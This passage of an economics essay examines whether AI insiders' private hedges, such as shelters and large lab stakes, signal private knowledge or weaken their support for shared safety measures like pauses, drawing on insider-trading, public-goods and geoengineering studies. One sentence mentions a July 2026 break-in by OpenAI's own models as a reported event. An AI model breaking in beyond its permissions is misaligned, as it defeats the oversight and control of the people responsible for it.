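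A later study suggests that the well-informed members may be the leaders. Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, compared congressional leaders with similar members who never became leaders. The two groups' investments did about equally well before the leaders were promoted, but afterwards the leaders' investments did better by 47 percentage points a year. Klement, in *Congressional leaders are magnificent investors*, gives the period as 1995 to 2021 and stresses that leaders are a small subset of members, so a few very successful portfolios could raise the average a lot.

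The leaders sold shares before regulators acted against the companies, and bought shares in companies that later won more government contracts. Their returns were also higher when their party controlled the chamber. Some of this advantage may come from influencing events as well as hearing about them early. Lab executives similarly influence their own labs' release dates, prices and partnerships, and know about them early.

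### What the informative dealings had in common

Informative trades usually concerned a specific asset. A director who sells shares in one company is probably reacting to something about that company, whereas someone who builds a shelter could be responding to any of a dozen dangers. A hedge on an AI lab's shares is also specific, but it concerns the lab's value. An employee who bought a collar on Anthropic shares might expect a terrible accident, a cheaper Chinese rival or disappointing sales, and only the accident would have much to do with upheaval.

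Insiders' dealings were also more informative when they concerned the near future. The irregular traders' advantage lasted about six months, and the falls that followed the collars came within a year. A mortgage manager who felt uneasy in 2005 couldn't have known whether house prices would fall in 2006 or 2010. Most AI hedges are just as vague about timing, since a shelter or a plot of land can serve its owner for decades. A purchase would be an exception if the buyer shared the view, reported after the companies' "day after" exercises, that a major incident could come within six to twelve months.

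A break from habit is harder to observe. Sam Altman has kept emergency supplies since at least 2016, so he is something like a routine trader, and buying more antibiotics would be weak evidence that he had learned anything new. Anthropic's directors and officers have been able to trade its listed shares only since November 2026, so nobody can apply the three-year test to those trades before 2029. Even then, lock-ups will have determined when many of the early sales took place. Ordinary researchers don't have to report their sales.

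Finally, the researchers had a comparison group of analysts and lawyers, whose purchases showed how many homes prosperous people were buying anyway. That baseline gives one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, and it is still missing for AI insiders' hedges.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a correct forecast. The mortgage managers' homes were a specific asset, and Cheng and colleagues had two good comparison groups, but the confidence they detected among the managers turned out to be wrong.

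Shelters have one advantage over share sales as evidence, because securities law doesn't stop a researcher who has seen an alarming test result from buying a farm. Trading shares on important unpublished information is often illegal, and Cohen and colleagues found that irregular traders made up a smaller part of the market after the regulator publicised more insider-trading cases. Some of the best-informed people may therefore not trade at all.

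### Knowing the next model but not the reaction

An AI insider may know months before the public that a model can do an accountant's job or help design a virus, but has no special information about most of what determines the consequences. Whether accountants then lose their wages depends on employers, courts, regulators and professional bodies, and the risk that someone releases a virus depends on criminals and on how well the safeguards work.

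The mortgage managers had the same difficulty. Many of them priced the securities as part of their job and could study the underlying loans. But the crash also depended on house prices across the country and on how lenders and investors would behave once prices fell. By contrast, the directors in Cohen and colleagues' study mostly had to predict their own company's next few announcements.

The pandemic shows how much the market's reaction to an event can differ from the course of the event itself. Someone with perfect knowledge of the virus in February 2020 would have been right to sell shares. But the American market regained its February peak by August, while the virus was still killing about a thousand Americans a day. An investor who stayed out because the virus was still spreading would have missed the recovery. Something similar could happen with AI. Long-term bond yields fell around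 major model releases, although one prominent theory predicted a rise. A lab employee who knew every release date in advance could still have lost money by betting on that theory.

Insiders' dealings should therefore be most informative about events close to the lab. If an employee bet against a software company a week before the lab released a rival product, the bet would be informative in the same way as Mr Johnson's December sale, and probably illegal. If six members of a lab's security team moved their families out of the city in the same week, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a serious incident. They would have no such reason if the chief scientist had bought a cabin ten years ago, even out of a sincere fear of AI.

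## When would a private hedge weaken the case for shared safety?

A private hedge can matter even if it reveals nothing about the future, because it changes what its owner stands to lose. An executive whose family would be comfortable in a long blackout would benefit less from a sturdier grid, and so has less reason to pay for one. An executive whose fortune is in AI shares could lose money if AI development slowed, and so has a reason to oppose any delay. Owning a stake in an AI lab is probably a bigger problem for shared safety than owning a shelter.

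### What a shelter does to the value of prevention

A shelter is self-insurance, so it leaves its owner with less to lose in a disaster. A selfish owner's gain from a shared safety measure is the fall in the probability of disaster multiplied by the loss they would still suffer:

gain = Δ*p* × *B* × (1 − *q*)

Δ*p* is the fall in probability. As in the threshold formula, *B* is the loss without a shelter, and *q* is the share of that loss that the shelter removes.

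Suppose a billionaire could give $1 million to a project that lowers the probability of an AI disaster by 0.0001. If they value their loss in the disaster at $20 billion, the project is worth $2 million to them, twice what it costs. If they own a shelter that would prevent 60% of that loss, the remaining loss is $8 billion and the project is worth only $800,000 to them, so they would do better to keep the money.

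That calculation assumes the shelter works equally well in every disaster the project might prevent, but real shelters help mainly during disruption. If disruption makes up a quarter of the loss the project averts, the shelter removes 60% of that quarter, or 15% of the total.

| | Part of the averted loss that the shelter covers | Owner's gain from the $1 million project | Does it pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
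| No shelter | 0% | $2 million | Yes |
| Shelter that works in every disaster | 60% | $0.8 million | No |
| Shelter that works only in disruption | 15% | $1.7 million | Yes |

With these figures, even a perfect shelter against disruption wouldn't change the decision, because the project would still be worth $1.5 million to the shelter's owner. The 60% shelter would change it only if disruption made up more than five-sixths of the averted loss.

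A shelter should therefore weaken its owner's interest in some measures much more than in others. A stronger power grid or a vaccine stockpile deals only with disruption, so the full 60% applies. Research on keeping control of advanced AI deals mostly with extinction or takeover, so its value to the owner hardly changes.

A private hedge can also reduce how much a donor gives, even when giving is still worthwhile. Suppose a donor has to give four times as much to reduce the risk by twice as much. The best donation is then proportional to the square of the loss the donor still faces. A shelter that covers 15% of the loss would cut the donation by 28%, and one that covers 60% would cut it by 84%.

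A private hedge could instead strengthen its owner's interest in some shared measures. Suppose a two-year blackout would cost an owner without a shelter $20 billion, and a six-week one would cost them $5 billion. A shelter with a year's food might cut the six-week loss to $0.5 billion but the two-year loss only to $19 billion, because the food and filters would run out. Repair crews who could restore power in six weeks instead of two years would then save the owner $18.5 billion with the shelter and $15 billion without it.

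The billionaire's own gain is a tiny part of the project's total benefit. If the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, the $1 million project is worth $1 billion to the world. A shelter owner who refuses to fund it because the private gain falls $200,000 short of the cost denies others a benefit thousands of times larger than that shortfall.

### What a lab stake does to the cost of a pause

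Suppose the government proposes a one-year pause in training more powerful models. The pause would cut the value of an investor's $1 billion stake in a lab by $100 million, because profits would arrive later and foreign rivals might catch up. It would also lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

The investor values survival at $5 billion, not counting the stake. Extinction would also wipe out the $1 billion stake, so the investor has $6 billion to lose, and cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $60 million to them. The pause would cost them $100 million, so they oppose it. Without the stake, the pause would be worth $50 million to them and cost them nothing, so they would favour it.

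The investor's stake in AI offers no protection against extinction, but it turns them against a pause that would reduce that risk, because a pause would lower the stake's value. A shelter can't have this effect, because it wouldn't protect its owner from extinction and a pause wouldn't reduce its value.

With these figures, an investor favours the pause only if they value survival at more than nine times their stake. Someone who values survival at $5 billion would favour it only if their stake were below about $556 million. An Anthropic employee with the average holding of about $44 million would have to value survival at more than about $400 million to favour it, which is far more than most people's choices about dangerous work imply.

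An ordinary shareholder with $20,000 in AI shares who values their own life at $5 million would lose $2,000 from the pause and gain safety worth about $50,000 to them. So a country where most people owned a few AI shares would probably still favour the pause, even if the founders and early investors didn't.

The investor's support also depends on the details of the pause. If it cut the risk by two points instead of one, it would be worth $120 million to the investor, who would support it. The investor might also support a pause that bound every leading lab, because their own lab would lose less ground. If that reduced the cost to $50 million, the $60 million gain from a one-point cut would be enough. An executive can therefore sincerely favour an international pause while refusing to stop alone.

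A stake held as insurance may not create this conflict. The translator with a $60,000 salary and $50,000 in AI shares would lose $5,000 from the pause if their shares fell by the same tenth. But if AI was about to take over translation, the pause would also give them another year's salary, and a one-in-ten chance of that is worth $6,000, more than they would lose on the shares. A stake gives its owner a financial reason to oppose a pause only when it is large compared with the income it protects, and a stake that large is mostly an investment.

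Giving shares away could also weaken the conflict. If the investor had irrevocably pledged 80% of the stake to charity, the pause would cost them personally only $20 million, and they would gain $52 million. But Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges, and a donor who cares about the charity's money as much as their own would still count the full $100 million as a loss.

### People who can't buy the hedge

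The opposite problem may arise for people who have no stake. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, argues that ordinary investors buy public AI shares to protect themselves against displacement but can't buy enough of the right ones, so they may want to block AI that would benefit them on average. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen, who works at the US Federal Reserve Board, gave them an outline and a set of tests, let them revise repeatedly, and corrected a few errors by hand.

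Chen's model has two groups. The AI owners hold private stakes, such as founders' shares and shares in unlisted companies. Everyone else is represented by a single household, which can buy only public shares. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can produce. In the main version, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the household's portion of it, so the household consumes 25% less.

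Public AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the leap and 32% afterwards. Because the economy has also grown, their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most after the leap, when the household is poorer. With the risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after the leap as before it, so the household will pay a high price for shares that pay out then.

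The price of a share divided by its yearly dividend is *A* / (1 − *A*), where

*A* = *β*(1 + *g*)^(1 − *γ*) × [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *ξ*) × *h*^(−*γ*) × Γ]

*β* measures patience and is 0.96. *g* is normal growth of 2%, and *γ* is risk aversion, set at 4. *p* is the yearly chance of a singularity, and *ξ* is the chance that a singularity kills everyone. *h* is the household's consumption after the leap as a fraction of its consumption before, set at 0.75. Γ is the growth in dividends, which is 3.2 for AI companies and 1.2 for others.

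For ordinary companies, with a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, *A* is about 0.93, and a share costs 13.3 times its dividend. The formula is only approximate for AI companies, because each singularity leaves them less of the economy to take over. It would put their shares at about 76 times dividends in the same case, compared with 26.5 in the exact calculation. The exact results are:

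| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares: price / dividend | Other shares: price / dividend | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance of displacement is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends. A risk of extinction shrinks the difference, because extinction would leave nobody to collect the dividends.

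The model shows that fear of displacement could raise AI share prices, but there is little evidence yet that it has. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference and that the S&P 500 also contains plenty of AI companies. Investors who simply expect AI to be profitable would also bid up the shares.

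### Blocking AI that is good on average

Chen then changes the model so that the household can pay to stop AI, and a singularity is more likely to help the household than to hurt it. In the paper's numerical example, the household starts with 70% of all consumption. A singularity has a 70% chance of more than doubling the household's consumption and a 30% chance of cutting it by a quarter. If everyone survives, the household's average gain is over 70%. Yet it would rather give up 1% of its consumption forever to have the government stop AI.

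If the household could buy the private stakes, it would change its mind, because it could trade some of its gains in the good outcome for protection in the bad one and consume 50% more in either case. On this view, some people call for a halt to AI because they face a loss they can't insure against in any market, not because they fear technology.

The result depends heavily on how much the household dislikes risk. The example sets risk aversion, *γ*, at 10, whereas the share-price calculations use 4. At 10, the household finds the gamble about as bad as a certain 14% cut in consumption, but at 4 it finds it as good as a certain gain of about 8.5% and would let AI go ahead. The good outcome is also strange, because the household ends up with all of the economy's consumption and the AI owners with none.

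Extinction causes a more serious problem. Chen warns in the preface, the part written without AI, that the blocking result is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction risk is excluded. The agents' tests should have caught this, but didn't. The agents included a 5% chance that a singularity kills everyone. Their formula gives every standard of living a negative score, but they scored extinction as zero, which ranks it above being alive.

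Without extinction in the numerical example, the household would still stop AI if doing so cost 1% of consumption, but not if it cost 2%. If the model treated extinction as a terrible outcome, a household with perfect insurance against displacement might still want to stop AI. Chen's result could therefore explain why people who fear losing income oppose AI, but it doesn't explain opposition from people who fear that AI will kill them.

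Ordinary people can buy more of the hedge now than when Chen released this version in July 2026. *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026) describes Anthropic's November listing as the first chance for individual investors to own frontier AI, though they could already buy shares in Google's parent company and Meta. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) adds that index funds and workplace retirement plans could soon hold Anthropic's shares, so many Americans may acquire a small stake without choosing to.

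Anthropic's listing still left most of the company with insiders and earlier investors. *Anthropic makes mega $81B IPO* (Rogers, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any listing. At the offer price, the shares sold were only about a twentieth of the company, although more will become available as lock-ups expire over the next year. A household with no savings can't buy any. And the companies that eventually displace workers may not exist yet, in which case nobody can buy their shares.

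Chen's alternative is for governments to promise transfers in advance. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger but leaves the household consuming half what it did before. If the government then takes 30% of the AI owners' consumption and wastes 27% of what it collects, the household still ends up consuming 3.5 times as much as it did originally, because even an inefficient tax raises a great deal in such a rich economy. The AI owners would still consume more than 20 times as much as before.

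Such a promise is a shared safety measure against displacement, and it would help people without savings more than access to AI shares would. But large shareholders would pay for it, so they have a private reason to resist it. Someone who holds a modest stake only as insurance against losing their wages has less reason to object, because they might receive more from the transfer than they lose in tax.

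### Leaving instead of complaining

Safety measures depend on people demanding them as well as paying for them, and someone with a private refuge may be less willing to demand them. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to decline, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining or organising to fix the problem). When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality may move their children to a private one. The public school then loses the people most likely to press for improvement, and it may decline further.

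Rich people with refuges could have the same effect on public safety. If a hundred influential families would spend a long blackout on their own ranches, a government that neglects the grid will hear fewer complaints from people it listens to. Losing those complaints could matter far more than losing the families' donations. Evan Osnos, who wrote the New Yorker's 2017 investigation of wealthy preppers, similarly accepts that fear is healthy if it leads people to prevent disasters, but calls elite survivalism "an act of withdrawal", in a passage that NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* quotes.

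The comparison with schools is imperfect, because a family that changes schools has left the old one, while shelter owners still depend on the same roads and banks as everyone else until disaster strikes. If they do retreat to their shelters, they will leave behind most of what they value. No place is beyond the reach of a hostile superintelligence, so Hirschman's argument gives little reason to expect shelter owners to stop speaking up about the risk of extinction.

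Hirschman thought that danger often provokes voice. In his 1980 article *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he observes that customers who dislike a food's taste or a car's looks will buy something else, but some will protest if the food is a health hazard or the car is unsafe. Protest usually takes time and effort, which tempts people to let others do it. But when the public interest is at stake, some people find campaigning rewarding in itself. For them, a shelter removes a selfish reason to campaign but leaves the main reason in place.

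Scholars also disagree about whether complaints work only when the complainer can leave. *Taking Voice Seriously*, an article on how political scientists have used Hirschman's ideas, criticises a 2017 model by William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder in which a government listens only to citizens who could credibly leave and whose departure would hurt it. On that account, a Swedish industrial family that could take its capital abroad kept its taxes low without having to protest. The article replies that people with no way out sometimes organise because they are stuck, and that governments learn things they didn't know from their protests.

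A bunker gives its owner very little of the power that the 2017 model describes. A government loses tax revenue and jobs when a billionaire moves a company abroad, but almost nothing when the billionaire stocks a bunker. So a shelter may reduce its owner's desire to complain without making the complaints any more effective. But if a lab can move to another country, its threat to leave could weaken a safety law that everyone else wants.

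Leaving can also amplify a complaint. Hirschman (1993) revisited the theory after the collapse of East Germany, where emigration and mass protests together helped bring down the government in 1989. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a small example, since he warned the public as he left and gave up his job to be heard. Someone who retires to a private island, by contrast, gives up very little and needn't tell anyone why.

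### Shareholders who stay and argue

A stake in an AI lab can give its owner a say in how the lab is run, which partly offsets the financial reason to oppose a pause. Investors once followed what Hirschman calls the Wall Street rule, that shareholders who dislike a company's management should sell. That began to change around 1970, when campaigners put pressure on General Motors, and universities that owned its shares had to respond. Many universities decided that on issues such as pollution and racial discrimination, they should keep their shares and try to change the company, selling only if that failed.

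An AI investor could do the same by pressing for more safety testing. This is most plausible when the testing costs shareholders little. The investor with $1 billion would support a new test that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point and delayed profits by a week, since the lower risk would be worth $6 million to them and the delay might cost them about $2 million. They would still oppose the year-long pause.

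Few shareholders have enough votes to force the issue, though. At Anthropic, the founders' company controls a narrow majority of votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. That gives them legal room to accept a costly delay that many shareholders oppose, but doesn't oblige them to.

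### How much selfishness the examples need

Both worked examples assume that the owner cares only about their own losses, and a little concern for other people would reverse both decisions. For the billionaire with the 60% shelter, the benefit of the safety project fell $200,000 short of its cost. They would fund it if they valued everyone else's losses in the disaster at $2 billion, or about 25 cents for each person on Earth. For the investor who opposed the pause, the benefit fell $40 million short of the cost. They would support the pause if they valued the survival of everyone else at $4 billion, or about 50 cents per person.

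Many shelter owners presumably care that much about their friends and grown-up children alone. Some technologists also disapprove of prepping because they think it diverts attention from other people. Max Levchin, who co-founded PayPal with Peter Thiel, considers it a moral miscalculation. *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017), an online discussion of the New Yorker investigation, quotes him as saying he asks people who fear a revolt of the poor how much they have given to their local homeless shelter.

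A shareholder who cares about others won't always favour a pause. An investor who believes AI will soon cure cancer may oppose a year's delay for the sake of patients. A large stake also gives its owner a financial motive to believe that a pause would do little good. If the investor thought a pause would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, they would have to value other people's survival at about $94 billion, or $12 per person, before supporting it. They could sincerely care about humanity and still make a mistake that suits their own interests. A shelter doesn't create this motive, because its owner loses no money if AI turns out to be dangerous.

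Preparing for a disaster could also make people take the danger more seriously. Someone who fits out a refuge has to decide how many months of food to buy, which relatives to invite and what to do when a water filter breaks. Making these decisions can lead them to imagine particular people going hungry, where before they saw only an abstract risk. If planning the shelter led the billionaire to value the loss at $30 billion instead of $20 billion, the $1 million safety project would be worth $1.2 million to them even with the shelter covering 60% of the loss, so they would pay for it after all.

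Henry, the safety researcher with the germ-proof tent, both prepares for disaster and gives generously to prevent one. But he was already worried enough to work on AI safety, so the tent probably didn't create his concern. Other owners might feel relieved once their shelter is finished and stop thinking about the danger. We can't tell from theory alone which reaction is more common, but there is evidence from people who bought private protection against other risks.

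## Have people with private protection done less for shared safety?

People sometimes stop contributing to shared protection once they can protect themselves, but the clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which private protection was complete. Studies that only told people about a backup plan mostly found no change, and in another experiment, Israeli voters given small holdings of shares became more supportive of peace talks. AI insiders who own shelters have taken opposing positions on safety, and so have those with large stakes in AI labs.

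### A game in which self-reliance ended cooperation

Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, put 200 people into groups of four and gave each group a problem like that of a village facing a flood, where villagers can build one dam around the whole village or each wall off their own house. In every round, members had 90 units of money on average. The dam cost 180 units and protected everyone, including those who paid nothing. Anyone left unprotected lost whatever they hadn't spent.

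When members could not buy private walls, groups built the dam 78% of the time. The researchers then offered walls at prices between 45 and 75 units, and groups built the dam less often at lower prices. When all four members had 90 units and a wall cost 45, no group built the dam, and 93% of members protected themselves.

Private walls completely crowded out the shared dam, but at that price the group wasted nothing, because four walls cost the same 180 units as the dam. The harm was greater in groups where two members had 120 units and two had 60. The poorer pair couldn't afford the dam without help, and the richer pair often gave nothing. As walls got cheaper, the gap between rich and poor widened, and the poorer members ran the highest risk of losing everything.

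Even so, unequal groups built the dam 26% of the time when walls were cheapest. How much the richer members gave depended largely on how generous they had been to a stranger in a separate task. When asked whether to hand the decision to an outsider, 37% of the richer members voted in favour, compared with 51% of the poorer members. The outsiders would have favoured shared solutions and narrowed the wealth gap.

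The richer players resemble shelter owners, but shelters should reduce contributions to shared protection less than the game's walls did. A wall removed all of its owner's need for the dam, whereas a shelter protects only partly and only in some disasters. A wall also used up at least 37% of a richer player's money, while a billionaire can build a shelter for less than 1% of their wealth and still have plenty to give.

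### Fallout shelters and bottled water

The sociologist Andrew Szasz thinks private protection has similar effects outside the laboratory. In his book *Shopping Our Way to Safety*, he calls it an "inverted quarantine" when people isolate themselves from a danger, for example by drinking bottled water or moving to a gated suburb, rather than isolating the danger as a community. In an article from his university, UC Santa Cruz, he argues that such products act as a political "anesthesia" and make buyers much less willing to join others in demanding change.

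One of his historical examples is the American fallout-shelter boom of 1961. That July, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy said on television that families outside the blast zone of a nuclear attack could survive if they had a shelter. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), a history of the trade that followed, describes how federal officials relied on private firms to sell home shelters and offered loans for models costing up to $10,000. One manufacturer claimed to sell 200 a week.

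The boom soon collapsed, and an estimated 600 shelter companies filed for bankruptcy over the next two years. Only hundreds of thousands of people built shelters, not millions, which Szasz takes as evidence that Americans considered private protection against nuclear war and rejected it. He thinks this rejection led to many of the later arms-control agreements. On this view, the country might have tolerated a longer arms race if its families had been well sheltered.

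The evidence for that last step is thin. In *Shop Till You Drop?*, a critical review of the book in The New Atlantis, Jeremy Lott suggests that the Soviet Union may instead have been alarmed by how many Americans were ready to sit out a war in backyard shelters. Many owners also hid their shelters, so the true number may be higher.

Families may also have rejected shelters because the products were poor, rather than because they opposed private protection. According to *The Struggle to Sell Survival*, a Las Vegas swimming-pool company turned an old pool design upside down and called it a shelter, and a Philadelphia customer found that his half-built shelter had no ventilation. But the same history also reports that many people objected to selling survival at all and questioned the value of private protection over communal survival. To show that owning a shelter led people to do less for shared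 safety, someone would have to compare how much shelter owners and similar neighbours without shelters did for arms control.

Lott offers the ozone layer as a counterexample. Governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying it even though people could protect themselves from ultraviolet light with sunscreen, which health campaigns were promoting at the time.

The evidence on drinking water looks more like crowding out. *The Profits of Distrust* (2022), a book about Americans' trust in their water supply, finds that people who drink bottled water are less likely to take part in politics, and that voting rates fall as consumption rises. It also reports that tap-water drinkers are more willing to pay higher rates to improve the public system. The book argues that leaving the public supply itself has political effects. But people who distrust the government have a reason both to avoid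 its water and not to vote, so drinking bottled water may not be the cause.

### Hearing about a backup plan

Climate researchers have tested a related worry, that people will care less about cutting emissions once they hear of another way to limit the damage. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) gave people a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or protect against drought, depending on the version.

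The researchers found no evidence that reading about drought protection reduced concern about climate change or support for cutting emissions. Political moderates who read about it gave climate change a higher priority, perhaps because the text reminded them of the danger, but a second experiment didn't reproduce this result.

A more dramatic backup plan is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) used real money to study how people react to this idea. They divided 658 Germans into three groups. One read about climate change, another also read about the particles, and the third read a longer text about climate change alone. Everyone received €10 and could buy carbon offsets at €1 each or keep the money.

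People who had read about the particles bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 in the first group and 4.22 in the last. Those gaps could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for attitudes and background, the gap with the first group grew to about 0.8 offsets, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

The adjustment is a weakness because participants answered the attitude questions after reading the texts, which may have changed their answers. The researchers also excluded nearly half of those who finished, mostly for finishing too quickly or answering "don't know". Still, people who thought the particles would work had the most reason to relax, and they bought about as many offsets as people who had never heard of them.

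Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran a larger test with 2,284 Americans. They hid its purpose by mixing the climate text with others on abortion and gene editing. They measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions, support for a carbon tax, and intentions to reduce emissions. Reading about ways to block sunlight had no significant effect on any of these, and the researchers could rule out a large effect.

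Earlier experiments had mixed results. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite one in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, and another in which it increased support for a carbon tax. In a third, people played a climate-disaster game as either citizens or policymakers. The policymakers expected citizens to make less effort once a backup existed, but the citizens didn't. People may therefore overestimate how much a backup changes others' behaviour, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that owning a shelter makes people do less for shared safety.

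These experiments are only a rough guide to private hedges. Participants read about reflective particles, which they didn't own and which would cool the planet for everyone. The sums were also tiny. In the American study, people could earn at most £0.45 to give away. The results count against the idea that knowing about protection makes people careless, but someone who has paid for their own may behave differently.

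### Shares that made voters more favourable to peace

The best evidence on financial stakes comes from Israel, and it shows the reverse of crowding out. Before the March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group or to a group that could trade Israeli or Palestinian shares. Participants in the trading group started with holdings of about $50 or $100 and could buy or sell up to a tenth of them each week. Anyone who ignored a weekly decision lost that tenth.

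| | Control group | Offered shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voted for parties that favoured restarting peace talks | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Voted for parties sceptical of peace talks | 35.8% | 31.2% |

The rise in support for the pro-talks parties is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall for the sceptical parties is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

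Investors probably didn't vote this way to raise the value of their shares. Jha and Shayo made about a third of them give up their shares just before the election, and the effect was at least as strong in that group. Investors had become more likely to expect a peace agreement to help Israel's economy, and the effect on voting intentions was still there a year later. Almost none of the participants guessed that the study had anything to do with politics, so they probably weren't trying to please the researchers.

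For AI, the closest parallel is a broad index fund. A war or a long blackout would harm most companies, so someone who owns a little of everything can learn from their portfolio that a disaster would be expensive. A stake in an AI lab is different because its owner may profit from a race that increases the danger. The researchers expected a weaker effect from large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict. How someone learns about the economy from a $100 holding is also a poor guide to how a $1 billion holding affects its owner's judgement.

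### What AI insiders have said, funded and opposed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and invested early in Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel did not, so some people with refuges signed and others didn't. Signing required little of them, because the statement didn't mention any law, pause or sum of money.

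Political spending costs more, and AI money has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee started in August 2025, supports light national rules instead of separate state laws. It had raised about $125 million by the end of that year, much of it from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees by February 2026. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support stronger safeguards. These sums date from early in the 2026 campaign, so the final totals are probably larger.

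The table separates individuals' actions from their companies' actions where possible. "None known" means only that there is no well-known public example.

| Insider | Hedge held | Public warnings | Safety funding | Political spending | Regulation or a pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | Supplies and a self-sufficient ranch | Signed the 2023 statement | OpenAI funds safety research | $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration; OpenAI's president funds Leading the Future | Asked for licensing in 2023, opposed government approval of releases in 2025, and says he would pause if necessary |
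| Zuckerberg | Underground shelter; Meta shares | Dismissed fears of takeover in 2016; did not sign | Meta funds safety research; no major personal gifts known | Meta funds its own committees | Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI |
| Thiel | New Zealand citizenship and land; lab stakes through his venture firm | Did not sign; warns more about the people who want to stop AI | Early donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Large gifts to Republican candidates, not specifically about AI | Opposes global controls |
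| Sutskever | Proposed a bunker; stake in his own lab | Signed | Co-led a safety team at OpenAI, then founded Safe Superintelligence | None known | No campaign for a law or pause known; expects labs to cooperate more |
| Anthropic's founders | Lab stakes | Dario Amodei signed | Anthropic funds safety research; founders' pledges have no fixed recipients | Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action | Anthropic supports some safety laws but has kept building |
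| Tallinn | Stake in Anthropic | Signed this and an earlier letter calling for a pause | Gave about $51 million in 2024, mostly to reduce existential risks | None known | Favours strict limits on advanced AI |

Altman's hedge has stayed roughly the same since 2016, while his position on regulation has moved back and forth. In 2023 he asked Congress for an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By September 2026, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he was saying that OpenAI shouldn't train or release models without a credible case that people could control them.

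Altman could also point to some actions, as Fortune reports that OpenAI had paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop development, and he alluded to a pact with rivals to slow down. According to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page the following month, he said the world should accept some "bad things" from AI, as the industry signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement. Altman's ranch can't explain these swings because he owned it through most of them. Growing competition, a new administration and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's own models are more plausible explanations.

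Thiel's record is another reason to doubt that a refuge determines its owner's politics. He gave money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger from superintelligent AI, around the time he became a New Zealand citizen. In lectures in 2025, he argued that fear of disasters such as runaway AI could help a global tyranny take power. He was already a citizen while funding safety research, so citizenship alone doesn't explain his later hostility.

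### Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic's founders

Tallinn is the best example of someone who owns a stake in an AI lab and still supports safety measures. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. By then he had funded safety research for years and helped found two organisations that study existential risk. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, published a letter in March 2023 asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tallinn signed it, although the pause would have applied to Anthropic, which he partly owned.

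Supporting the pause may have been less of a sacrifice for him than it seems. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time, so a pause that bound everyone could have helped it catch up. But he has also given away a lot of money, including about $51 million in 2024. He had promised to give at least the value of 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency Ether at that year's lowest price, or about $42 million. The promise wasn't a mission hedge because he tied it to Ether rather than AI shares, though he could still use profits from Anthropic as one.

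Tallinn has described investing in AI companies as a way to have a concerned voice inside them. But his money also helped Anthropic become one of the leaders in the race, which weakens this defence. It's hard to know whether a less careful investor would have provided the same money on the same terms.

His absence from lists of American political donors says little, because US law bars most foreigners from funding election campaigns.

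Anthropic's founders have a mixed record on shared safety. Nolan reports that they left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. In 2025 the company supported a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and Dario Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. But in February 2026 Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

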